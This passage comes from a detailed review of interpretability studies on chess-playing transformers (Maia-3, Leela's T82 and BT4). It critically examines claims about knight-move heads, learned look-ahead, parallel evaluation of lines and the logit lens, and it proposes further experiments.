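| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Bad move with a real threat | +0.27 |
| Hollow attack on the queen | +0.56 |
| Bad quiet move | +0.78 |

Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor". He thinks it supports knight moves that create real threats, but that its most distinctive role is to suppress pointless ones.

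The evidence against the fork label is convincing, but the new label is less secure. Head 5 contributes to the score that Litman used to classify moves as good or bad. A head that added random amounts to knight moves would also tend to raise the moves ranked first and lower those ranked outside the top ten. Some of the contrast between good and bad moves therefore comes from how Litman selected them. An independent engine such as Stockfish could classify the moves instead. The hollow attacks are better evidence in this respect because Litman chose them by what they attack.

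Head 5 might also only carry information about the landing square back to the knight's square, for later layers to use in judging the move. Without that information, the network would distinguish less between good and bad knight moves, so good moves would score lower and bad ones higher, which is the pattern in the table. Litman suggested in the earlier post that the head might route knight moves. A researcher could test this explanation by keeping the head's attention weights fixed and replacing the content it carries with content from a similar square where the knight would be lost. If the head only transmits information, the effect on the move should depend on the replacement.

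The label also doesn't carry over directly to other versions of Maia-3. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated every head in the 23-million-parameter version. At the highest rating setting, two heads in layers 5 and 7 together accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. A third head, in layer 2, contributed to forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. That makes it a better candidate for a general fork head, but it may also support moves that aren't forks.

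A component named after a tactic should matter when another piece carries out that tactic, and should matter much less when the same piece makes a similarly strong move without it. Head 5 clearly failed the pawn test and also affected ordinary knight moves. Testing more knight forks could not have revealed the first failure. BT4's feature for a knight that can defend h7 needs similar tests. If its role is defensive, it should have little effect on strong knight moves that defend nothing, and something similar should appear when a bishop can defend h7 instead.

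### Whether a fork is the sum of two threats

In online comments, Litman has suggested that forks may have no separate representation in Maia-3, because a fork's score is roughly the sum of the scores for its two threats. The edited boards in his second post allow a test. Let b be the knight move's score without either threat, c the amount added by the check, and q the amount added by the attack on the queen. If the threats simply add up, the fork should score b + c + q, and

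I = z(fork) − z(check only) − z(queen attack only) + z(neither)

should be zero. The last term is needed because the two scores being subtracted both include b. A positive I means that the fork scores more than its separate threats predict.

Litman found that the value of *I* stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. He concluded that forks are mostly compositional, but noted that a dedicated fork feature might exist at the final layer.

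The rise at the end deserves more weight, because Maia-3 chooses its move from the final scores. Adding 1.5 to a move's score multiplies its odds by about 4.5. The values near zero in early layers mean little if all four versions of the move still have low scores there. The calculation also compares raw scores from different boards, so adding the same amount to every move's score on one board can change I without changing the probabilities. Measuring the knight move against the same few unrelated moves on all four boards would reduce this problem.

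Litman's later study of the 23-million-parameter version suggests the opposite. As the rating setting rises, the average depth of the heads that affect a knight fork increases by 0.86 layers, compared with 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. Litman considers this consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. But average depths need not add up even when scores do, so this isn't a direct test of the hypothesis.

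Transcoder features could provide one, although Litman did not have access to those Monroe and colleagues trained. A true fork feature should be active on the original boards and inactive on those with only one of the threats. Removing it should eliminate most of the extra 1.5 but barely change the scores for the separate threats.

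## Testing whether the network represents future moves

A knight fork works because of the capture that follows it, but Litman measured the score of the forking move and didn't look for the capture inside the network. Jenner and colleagues designed their study of T82 to find a representation of a later move in the network and test whether the network's current move depends on it. Later studies of look-ahead in Leela build on their method.

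In the running example, the g6 puzzle, White's knight gives check on g6 (Ng6+) and Black's pawn on h7 has to take it. The capture opens the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and mate the king on h8. The target square is g6 for the first and second moves and h4 for the third.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, since even human players judge many positions without calculating. They wanted positions in which a quick impression of the board would probably not be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. To filter them, they used Little Demon 2, a Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met these conditions:

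- The weak network gave none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than 10%.
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

Both networks received each position in the line separately. T82 therefore had to choose the knight move in the starting position and the rook's mate in the position after the capture. The condition on the reply ensures a definite third move to look for, because if Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose.

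About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reuses these puzzles but gives the weak network's thresholds as 5% and 70%, so anyone rebuilding the dataset should take the values from the published code.

Jenner and colleagues later wrote in a forum post that their first results, on ordinary tactics puzzles, were noisy and often small, and that filtering the puzzles with a weaker network immediately made the results cleaner. They chose the filtering thresholds by looking at puzzles rather than experimental results, but they decided to filter after getting those weak early results. The findings therefore describe what T82 does on hard tactical puzzles that a much weaker network fails, and don't measure how often T82 looks ahead during a game.

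### Altered boards that affect only the stronger network

The main experiment compares each puzzle with a slightly altered version in which the winning move no longer works. To find these versions, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each of which added one pawn, removed one pawn, or moved one other piece to an empty square.

The researchers kept a candidate change only if it reduced T82's probability for the original best move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, because these often worked by creating a more attractive move, such as capturing a free queen. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

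In the g6 puzzle, the change is on h6, a square the rook's check must cross to reach the king. A pawn there would stop the mate but still let the knight move and the pawn capture it. The weak network's move probabilities barely change, while T82 shifts most of its probability away from the sacrifice.

### Activation patching square by square

Activation patching replaces part of the network's activations on the original board with the corresponding part from the altered board. Let h(l,s) be the vector for square s after layer l, and let h′(l,s) be the same vector on the altered board. The experimenter runs the original position, makes the replacement

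h(l,s) ← h′(l,s)

for one square and one layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The effect is

log odds of the best move before patching − log odds after patching.

Patching replaces an activation with the value the network produces on a legal, nearly identical board, rather than with zero. It doesn't change information that the two boards share, so it can find only the information that differs between them. This limit matters later for interpreting the opponent's reply.

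In the g6 puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 dominates in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two boards differ at h6 and the policy head reads the knight move's score partly from g6. Nothing in the network's design makes h4 special. The knight doesn't start or land there, and the boards are identical at that square.

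The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88. For a move that started at 50%, with log odds of 0, the new probability is

1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / 7.55 ≈ 13%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a 50% move to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 others had the largest effect. But a move to which T82 initially gives 90% would still have 58% after a drop of 1.88, so an average effect of this size doesn't always change which move T82 prefers.

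Because patching h4 makes the knight move less likely rather than more, the square's vector can't hold only the option of moving the rook there immediately. It could also represent the rook's mating move after the capture, or it could record a fact about the present board, that a rook on h4 would face the king with only the h7 pawn in between. Adding a pawn on h6 would change both, so it wouldn't show which one the vector holds.

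### The attention head from h4 to g6

T82 must somehow move information from h4 to the squares that determine the knight move's score. To find out how, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. In the example, this weight is A(g6,h4). Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. "Time" here means only the order of the moves in the game, since the network does the whole computation in one forward pass.

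To test the interpretation, they set this one weight to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. It's remarkable that one of about 1.5 million attention weights can matter this much. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero together had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation.

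The same figures mean that the ablation lowers the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information, or the move may not depend on it. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect. He and his co-authors could explain many of these cases individually, but he acknowledged that this might not convince readers.

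Sacrifices account for most of the result. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, because the player often gives up a piece that the opponent then captures. When Jenner and colleagues analyzed the other 17% (roughly 3,800 puzzles) separately, nearly all their effects were weaker. For L12H12 the comparison reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one between the two target squares. The head may well have a different role in those puzzles. Its description as a link from a future move to the present one is well supported only for lines such as Ng6+.

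### Piece-movement heads

To work out what a rook on h4 would achieve, T82 must also move information to and from that square. Jenner and colleagues found many heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart, whether or not a knight stands on either of them. By inspecting attention patterns on random positions, they identified 22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook heads, which together make up about a fifth of all heads and are spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found few queen heads, probably because T82 combines rook and bishop heads for the queen.

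The researchers suspected that these heads help compute the consequences of a future move. In the g6 puzzle, rook heads could connect h4 to the squares a rook would attack from there, including those on the h-file. To test this, they blocked all information that left the third move's target square through heads for the piece making that move. They kept the connection to the piece's source square so the network could still represent the move itself.

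In the example, the experiment would cut all of h4's outgoing connections in the rook heads except the one to d4. The experiment used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that part of the line remained to be worked out after the third move. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

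The comparison between piece types is the most informative part of the study for interpreting the computation as tactical reasoning. It suggests that T82 uses information about the moves this particular piece could make from a square it hasn't reached yet. If the third move's target were simply an important square, cutting its connections along bishop or knight moves should also do considerable damage.

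However, this doesn't require the network to represent the board after two moves. A static pattern for the sacrifice on g6 would also depend on whether a rook on h4 has a line to h8, and rook heads are the obvious place to compute that. A random square is a weak control, since most squares have nothing to do with the tactic. A better control would be a square that the same piece could reach but where it would achieve nothing.

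Jenner and colleagues repeated all these interventions with the value head, measuring T82's log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the move. The results were similar, as expected, since the two heads share layers. Disrupting the follow-up therefore changes the network's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move.

### Reading the rook's move with a probe

None of the interventions directly identifies the third move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's target square t, it assigns every square y a probability of being the third move's target:

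P(y) = softmax over y of [ (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) ].

U and V are learned matrices that reduce each square's vector from 768 numbers to 32, like the keys and queries of an attention head. The original also has a learned bias. In the example, the probe takes g6 as given and scores how well each of the other squares matches it. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece moves from.

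The probes were trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. The probe for the target square was most accurate after layer 12, at 92%. The same probe on a copy of T82 with random weights reached 15%. Choosing one of the 64 squares at random would give under 2%, so some of the answer is available from the layout of the pieces, but most of the accuracy depends on what T82 learned in training.

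The score is high partly because each puzzle has one clear line of play and was included only if T82 favored the third move when given the later position. A quiet position with several reasonable continuations might have no single third move to read from the network.

A probe also can't distinguish whether the network represents a move it will play later or a square that looks attractive now. Jenner told Filan he would worry about any claim about T82's mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. He added that subtracting the direction found by the probe often harms T82's play, but that random changes to the activations can do similar harm. The probe therefore shows that later moves can be decoded from T82's activations, but the evidence that T82 uses this information has to come from the patching and attention experiments.

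### The same sacrifice in BT4

Lin and colleagues traced a reasoning pathway in BT4 for what appears to be the same puzzle. In both studies, White has a mate in two that begins with Ng6+ and ends with the rook mating on h4, and Black's h7 pawn guards g6. However, Lin and colleagues don't say that they took the position from the earlier study.

In the pathway, a feature on g6 represents the h7 pawn's coverage of that square. A group of rook-attack features is active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carries information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found the same route in T82. Here, the information on h4 is also labeled as concerning a rook attack, and the pathway includes a fact about Black's reply.

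A similar route in a separately trained network, found with a different method, makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to T82. But Lin and colleagues don't give effect sizes for this pathway or report any targeted test of it. Their claim to a more detailed account of the look-ahead depends on labels for features in one position. The h7 pawn also already guards g6 in the current position, so the coverage feature doesn't show that BT4 represents the capture as a future event.

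Zeroing the layer-14 feature's attention entry from h4 to g6 would allow a direct comparison with T82. This should affect the knight move's score much less when there is a pawn on h6, because moving the rook to h4 then no longer gives mate.

### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the experiments on T82 to longer lines and reports that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead". Here, as elsewhere in the study, each player's turn counts as one move, so a seven-move line contains four moves by the player and three by the opponent. If the line ended in mate, chess players would call it mate in four.

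For the fifth move, Cruz used the original puzzles. For the seventh, he assembled about 2,200 new ones under looser rules, which allowed the weak network to give the first move a probability of up to 20% and set no condition on the reply. Patching the fifth move's target square noticeably lowered the log odds of the first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe for its target square did only slightly better than one on a random network. The evidence is reasonably good for the fifth move, which is the player's third, but "up to seven moves" includes a move for which the signal has almost disappeared.

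The strength of the effect depended heavily on where the pieces landed. Cruz labels each puzzle by numbering its target squares in the order they first appear. The g6 puzzle is type 112, because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. The table lists the attention heads that had the largest effect when he patched them in three-move puzzles.

| Type | Where the moves land | Heads with a strong effect |
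|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three on the same square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands where the reply landed | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

A similar ordering held at greater depth. Patching the square of a later move had the most effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, as in type 112. It had less effect when all three squares differed, and the least when the player moved to the square where the opponent's piece had just arrived. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves, but only partly for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's target to the first in some longer lines.

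Cruz concludes that T82 applies general mechanisms at different points in a line, rather than having a separate one for each depth. This is plausible, but he also reports that some longer puzzle types don't follow the rule, and some types had only a little over 50 examples.

L12H12's link from the third move to the first was also stronger in lines that ended in mate. Another head, L12H17, carried information between the same squares mainly in five-move puzzles, and more strongly when the line didn't end in mate. The two cases may require different information, since only a mate depends on the king's escape squares, or T82 may have learned separate routines for familiar kinds of combination. Cruz also used puzzles with two promising lines to test whether the network compares alternatives.

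### The case for learned patterns

Many of these results could also be explained by T82 having learned patterns that span several moves. A reader of the forum post by Jenner and colleagues illustrated this with the g6 puzzle. The network could learn that Ng6 is often a good move when three things are true of the current position: the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file.

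A pattern of this kind has to include the follow-up square, because the rook must be able to reach h4 and the h-file must be clear once the pawn has gone. A network that checked these conditions would probably use rook heads to compute the results, store some of them on h4, and send them to g6 to raise the knight move's score. Patching h4 or cutting the link from h4 to g6 would then lower that score, and a probe could find h4 by its relation to g6. Such a network would produce all the main findings without any general procedure for playing out moves.

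The training makes this explanation more credible. T82 learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier Leela, so its training data included the right answers to an enormous number of tactical positions. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained another chess transformer to play without search, which Jenner and colleagues rate as about equal to T82 at tactics puzzles. Their paper is titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Amortising planning means doing the work during training, so that the finished network can give the compressed result of many earlier searches without carrying out a new one. Jenner and colleagues themselves mention evidence that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which would suit a large collection of patterns.

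The disagreement is partly about the meaning of look-ahead. If a pattern includes a state on h4 representing the rook's mating move, and this state causes T82 to choose Ng6+, then the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. That is all Jenner and colleagues mean by look-ahead. The reader meant a general algorithm that predicts a move, goes to the resulting position, and assesses it. The experiments support the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

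Some findings fit the pattern account less well, because separate patterns for separate combinations wouldn't need to share encodings or mechanisms. A single pair of matrices correctly identifies the third move's target in 92% of new puzzles, whatever the piece or the part of the board, so T82 must encode the relation between first and third moves fairly uniformly. The piece-movement heads appear to contribute to many different tactics. The similar ordering for third and fifth moves also suggests that the network reuses some mechanisms.

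But training could also favour shared parts for patterns, since a network with limited capacity benefits from reusing them. The probe's training and test puzzles also came from the same collection, so the familiar combinations appeared in both. Cruz accepts that his study can't determine whether T82's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the same applies to the original experiments.

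### The missing role of the opponent's reply

A player who calculates Ng6+ has to consider Black's capture, because the mate on h4 depends on it. Yet neither study found that the squares of the opponent's moves had much effect on the first move. In the puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, Jenner and colleagues found no sign that the second move's target played a similar role to the third's. Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves. His probes could still read the opponent's moves with high accuracy, though the fourth move was harder to read than the fifth, so the information is present in T82.

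This looks like evidence for pattern recognition. If T82 went from the sacrifice to the capture and then to the mate, disrupting the capture should break the line. Jenner and colleagues suggest instead that the replies in their puzzles are obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

The g6 puzzle illustrates the second suggestion. Black's only reply to the check is to take the knight. If T82 lost the information that the pawn could capture, Ng6+ would look like immediate checkmate, so the move should become more attractive. A network that calculated the line correctly could therefore pass information about the capture without showing the drop that the experiment is designed to detect.

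The altered boards may also keep patching from detecting the reply. With a pawn on h6, Black can still capture on g6, so the activations that represent this capture should be much the same on both boards, and exchanging them should have little effect. If most of the altered boards spoil the follow-up but leave the reply intact, patching will detect the follow-up and miss the reply, even in a network that uses both.

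A fairer test would use altered boards that change the opponent's reply. In puzzles where the sacrifice works only because the opponent has to capture in a particular way, the experimenter could add a piece that allows a different capture but leaves the player's follow-up legal. If the network looks ahead, the squares involved in the new reply should then have a large effect on its choice of the sacrifice. Until someone tries this, the reply's weak effect is only slight evidence against planning.

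Jenner and colleagues used only solved puzzles, with good reason, since they wouldn't know which line to look for in a failed one. But this leaves another gap, because their data can't show whether the network ever represents the right follow-up without choosing the right first move. A failed puzzle in which T82 still represented the mate would show that it can, and Cruz found hints of this in L12H12's attention.

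### Experiments that would separate planning from patterns

All the interventions so far work by damaging the best move. Jenner told Filan that he would like to make the network choose a specific different move by adding information about a different future, but that he has no such result. In a position with two sacrifices, one preparing a mate on h4 and the other a mate on a8, an experimenter could disable both mates with extra pawns. Restoring only the activations for the mate on a8 should then make T82 choose the sacrifice that prepares it. Success would show much more precisely what these activations represent, but it wouldn't rule out stored patterns, because a pattern that includes the follow-up square could respond the same way.

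Another test would compare T82's representation of Rh4 on h4 before the knight sacrifice with the one after Black has taken the knight, when the rook can give mate immediately. If T82 looks ahead by applying what it has learned about moves to a later position, the two representations should be similar. An experimenter could transfer h4's vector from the later position into the altered board with the pawn on h6 and see whether this restores Ng6+. The pattern account gives no particular reason to expect that it would, since a condition for playing Ng6+ need not be represented in the same way as an immediate rook move.

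The most decisive test would be to change the rules of chess slightly, which Cruz proposes as an alternative to studying positions outside the training data. In the g6 puzzle, for example, suppose that a rook could move at most three squares sideways, but still any distance up or down the board. White's rook could no longer go from d4 to h4, and the sacrifice would just lose a knight. Researchers could retrain a copy of T82 under this rule, using only positions in which the change affects the current move but no later move in the line. They would then test the copy on puzzles like this one.

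If T82 computes follow-ups from how the pieces move, the retrained copy should stop playing Ng6+ here but still play it when the rook starts on e4. If T82 has stored the combination as a pattern, the copy should keep sacrificing the knight until it is trained on examples where such sacrifices fail. Adapting without those examples would be strong evidence for a general procedure. A failure to adapt would be harder to interpret, because brief retraining might change only the last layers and leave the old rule in the earlier ones, where T82 computes the follow-up.

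## Whether the network weighs several moves at once

The look-ahead experiments by Jenner and colleagues followed only the line T82 preferred, so they don't show whether the network compares lines. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that their results fit two different procedures. The network might start from an attractive mate and work back to the move that prepares it. Or it might take several candidate moves, find a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate the candidates.

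The policy head scores every legal move, so in one sense the network always considers them all. But it compares moves internally only if what it computes about one line changes what it computes about another. The softmax probabilities aren't evidence of this, because the softmax would divide probability among the moves even if the network had scored each one independently.

If the policy network compares moves, it does so less accurately than a simple external program that plays each legal move, runs the value head on the resulting position, and chooses the move with the best result. Jenner and colleagues note that this method plays better than the policy head alone, though it needs a separate forward pass for each move.

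### Path overlap

Lin and colleagues looked for separate reasoning about different moves in BT4. They took the two most probable moves in each position, ranked the active features by their influence on each move, and kept the top 100 for each. Path overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

O = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|.

If two sets of 100 share s features, O = s / (200 − s), so an overlap of 7.05% means about 13 shared features. In the table, BT4 counts as confident when its top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart and as torn when they are at most 20 points apart.

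| Positions | Path overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident | 1.63% | 3 |
| Torn | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that different moves depend on largely separate features, especially when BT4 is confident, and they describe this as parallel reasoning.

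The figure for random features matches 100 divided by 57,600, the number of combinations of an active feature and a square in one position. This suggests that the overlap measure treats the same feature on two squares as two different features. If so, a feature for squares the player's bishop can reach adds nothing to the overlap when its activation on h7 supports one move and its activation on d7 supports another. Counting features regardless of square would show how far the two moves depend on the same kinds of chess facts.

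A more serious problem with measuring influence on probabilities is that the probabilities of all moves must sum to one. Suppose BT4 gives its top two moves 95% and 3%, and a feature adds 0.1 to both scores. The second move's probability rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. A feature that adds 0.1 to the second move's score alone raises it by 0.3 points, about 50 times as much. The shared feature would probably not be among the second move's top 100, even though it raises both scores equally. If the two moves were at 30% and 25%, the same feature would raise their probabilities by 1.3 and 1.1 points and could easily be in the top 100 for both. The lower overlap in confident positions could therefore come from the softmax alone.

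Noise may also contribute, because in confident positions the second move has a probability of at most 10%, well below the level Lin and colleagues prefer for studying individual moves.

It also matters whether a feature counts as influential when it makes a move less likely, which the paper doesn't specify for this measure. In the position with the missed mate, ablating the g2 pawn detector made Qxh7 much more likely and fxg7 and Qxd7 much less likely. A ranking by size of effect would probably put this feature on the lists for all three moves, but a ranking by support would leave it off the list for Qxh7. Repeating the measurement with the scores before the softmax, and reporting support and opposition separately, would avoid both difficulties.

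### How the policy head separates the pathways

Even a better measure would probably find little overlap. BT4 computes a move's score from the final vectors of its source and target squares, so information about two moves has to end up in different places unless the moves share a square. A network that judged each move by a memorised pattern, without reasoning about what follows, would also have largely separate pathways.

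The higher overlap for moves from the same square fits this explanation. The scores of Qxh7 and Qxd7, for example, are a(h3)·b(h7) and a(h3)·b(d7). Both depend on a(h3), so a feature active on h3 can affect both. But the feature may change a(h3) in a direction that raises one score and lowers the other, so the overlap need not be high even for moves from the same square.

Lin and colleagues also measured how the influential features gather on the two squares. For each layer, they added up the sizes of the features' effects on each square i to get a total w(i), then calculated the share belonging to the move's own squares:

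R = [w(source) + w(target)] / Σ w(i).

If the influence were spread evenly over the board, R would be 2/64, or about 3%. Across 1,000 random positions, R rose with depth and came close to 1 by layer 14, the last layer. They also calculated the entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ q(i) log q(i), with q(i) = w(i) / Σ w(k).

With natural logarithms, H is 4.16 when all 64 squares have equal influence and 0.69 when two squares share it equally. H fell in the deeper layers, which confirms that fewer squares mattered there.

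Lin and colleagues present this as consistent with the design of the policy head, but in the last layer the design makes it almost unavoidable. After the final attention step, no information can move from other squares to a move's source or target square, so a feature in the last MLP that is active on another square can affect the move's probability only by changing the scores of competing moves. But the design doesn't determine when information reaches the source and target, so the earlier layers are more informative. In T82, the square of a later move still had a large effect at layer 10, which suggests that some of the decisive information reaches the move's own squares quite late.

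### Path cohesion and coupling

For the other two measures, Lin and colleagues again measure how much removing one feature changes the activation of a later one, this time as a percentage. Path cohesion is the average change over pairs of features from the same move's set. Path coupling is the average over pairs with one feature from each move's set. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups.

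This is more relevant to parallel reasoning than overlap is, since two separate sets of features could still strongly influence each other. But the policy head may explain part of the gap here too. Features on the same square can affect each other directly through that square's residual stream, while features on different squares can only do so through attention. Each pathway's features are concentrated on its own two squares, so features in the same pathway will often share a square. A fair comparison would match pairs of features by layer and by whether they share a square.

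The cohesion figure is surprisingly high. In a set of 100 features, a late feature typically has dozens of others before it. If their contributions added up to its activation, removing one would change that activation by a few percent on average. Removing almost any of them may switch the later feature off, perhaps by pushing it out of the 30 that can be active on a square. Or a few weak features may dominate the average, since an activation that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has changed by 400%. The median effect would be less sensitive to such cases.

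The copy of BT4 with random weights, suggested earlier as a control for the feature labels, would also be useful here, because any separation between pathways in that copy could not come from reasoning about chess.

### Puzzles with two good lines

Cruz's experiment on T82 comes closer to testing whether the network compares lines, because it disturbs one line and measures the effect on another. From about four million Lichess puzzles, he selected 609 in which T82 gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each move led to a reply and then a follow-up that T82 rated at 70% or more, and one of the two lines was the puzzle's solution. He excluded puzzles that ended in mate, which T82 seems to process differently, and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares.

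He then altered each board so that the first moves of both lines, A and B, remained legal but became much less attractive, and patched one square at a time. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect on A's first move. The altered board made A worse as well, so if the information on that square had mattered equally to both lines, patching it should have made A's first move less likely.

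The result suggests that the two lines compete. When patching disrupts the follow-up to one first move, T82 shifts towards the other move, as a player would after finding that a planned combination fails.

But the softmax would produce this shift even if T82 processed the lines in isolation. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 without changing A's, A's probability rises to 63% and its log odds rise by 0.73. Log odds don't remove the problem, because they compare A with all the other moves, including B.

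A third move C, unrelated to either line, would provide a better measure:

log [p(A) / p(C)] = z(A) − z(C).

B's score doesn't appear in this expression, so if patching B's follow-up raised A relative to several such moves, information about B would have affected A's own score.

The experiment still adds to the earlier evidence of look-ahead, because T82 apparently uses the follow-up squares of both lines. This counts against the idea that it picks one first move and looks ahead only from there. The results are averages, though, so T82 might represent A's follow-up in some puzzles and B's in others. Counting the puzzles in which each third-move square affects its own first move would settle this. The sample for each puzzle type is also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four types Cruz plots. In roughly half to two thirds of the puzzles, T82 also noticeably favored one of the two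 first moves.

Cruz found a more direct sign of separate processing in L12H12, the attention head that links the square of a later move to the square of the first. In these puzzles, the head mainly carried information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, and little passed between the lines. Comparing the lines would require some information to pass between them, but another head could carry it.

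In a few positions that Cruz constructed by hand, each with two different first moves leading to mate in two, the same head also connected the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other. He suggests that this may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. But a head that linked promising first moves to any mating square near the king would show the same pattern. Cruz found no similar positions in the Lichess database, and T82 sometimes chose neither mate in the ones he constructed.

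### Two mates and one evaluation

Jenner told Filan about a related, unpublished experiment that he and his co-authors tried on a few positions. Each position had two first moves that could start a similar mating attack. The network's evaluation stayed high when they disturbed one of these moves but collapsed when they disturbed both. Jenner compared this to a maximum or a logical "or", since either move is enough to win.

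The value head doesn't divide probability among moves, so competition in the policy head's softmax can't explain this result. Taking the better of two lines would be a simple form of comparison, but a network that only added up favourable evidence could behave in much the same way. If the log odds of winning were −3 without either mate and each mate added 5, the probability of winning would be 99.9% with both mates, 88% with one, and 5% with neither.

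Measuring the log odds would distinguish the two explanations. If the network adds evidence, disturbing each mate should lower the log odds by about the same amount, whereas if it takes a maximum, the log odds should hardly change until both mates are gone. Jenner said the main obstacle to a proper experiment was finding enough suitable puzzles automatically.

### Parallel lines and a search tree

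At its weakest, "parallel reasoning" means only that the network scores all the moves in one forward pass, which is true of any network with this kind of policy head. It could also mean that the network looks ahead along more than one line during that pass. Cruz's results make this plausible for T82. The measures from Lin and colleagues provide little evidence about it, because they don't test whether the features in a pathway represent future moves.

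Leela's search follows several lines and shifts later visits away from those that turn out badly. A move keeps a good evaluation only if it holds up against the opponent's best reply. Neither study shows the network doing anything equivalent.

The best place to look for the network comparing several moves is in how it handles the opponent's replies. The final softmax can't compare these replies, because the score of each move must already take all the replies to it into account. But the puzzles used to test look-ahead have one obvious reply to each first move, so the network doesn't need to compare replies to solve them.

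A suitable test would use sacrifices with two plausible replies, each requiring a different follow-up. Researchers would prepare four versions of each board, in which both follow-ups work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither works. The sacrifice is sound only on the first board, because on the others the opponent can choose a reply that refutes it. The calculation used earlier for knight forks applies here as well:

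I = z(both) − z(first only) − z(second only) + z(neither),

where z is the sacrifice's score relative to a few unrelated moves. If the network simply adds a bonus for each follow-up, I should be near zero. If it requires an answer to both replies, the score should be high only on the first board, and I should be clearly positive.

Researchers could then use patching to find where the network makes the comparison. Starting from the board where both follow-ups work, they would replace the activations on one follow-up's target square with those from the board where that follow-up fails. This change alone should lower the sacrifice's score almost as much as disabling both follow-ups. A stored pattern that requires both follow-ups to work could produce the same result, so the test could show that the network combines the lines, but not that it uses a general search procedure to do so.

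Another experiment could test whether the network shifts effort from one line to another, as a search does. Researchers would disrupt line B in an early layer, then check whether a probe reads the follow-up in line A more accurately in later layers. If the network processes the lines separately, the probe's accuracy for A should stay the same. An increase would mean that disrupting B had changed the computation of A before the policy head compared the two lines' scores.

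## Correct moves found inside the network and then dropped

The look-ahead experiments left out the puzzles that T82 fails. Sandmann and colleagues examined these and found thousands in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. They attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. If they are right, a tactical computation can be active in the network without determining which move it plays.

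### The logit lens

Litman used the logit lens on Maia-3. This method applies the output stage to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. It works in many language models because each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at an earlier layer has roughly the form the output stage expects.

Leela's layers also rescale the stream. If N stands for this normalisation and r for a fixed factor of about 2.34, each layer turns a square's vector h into h(new) in two steps:

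u = N(r·h + attention(h))

h(new) = N(r·u + MLP(u)).

N brings the entries of each square's vector to a standard mean and spread, multiplies each entry by a learned scale, and adds a learned offset. To stop the network after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the later normalisations, because the policy head was trained on vectors that had passed through them. They remove the offsets from these normalisations, counting them as part of the later layers' contribution. Keeping the offsets changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

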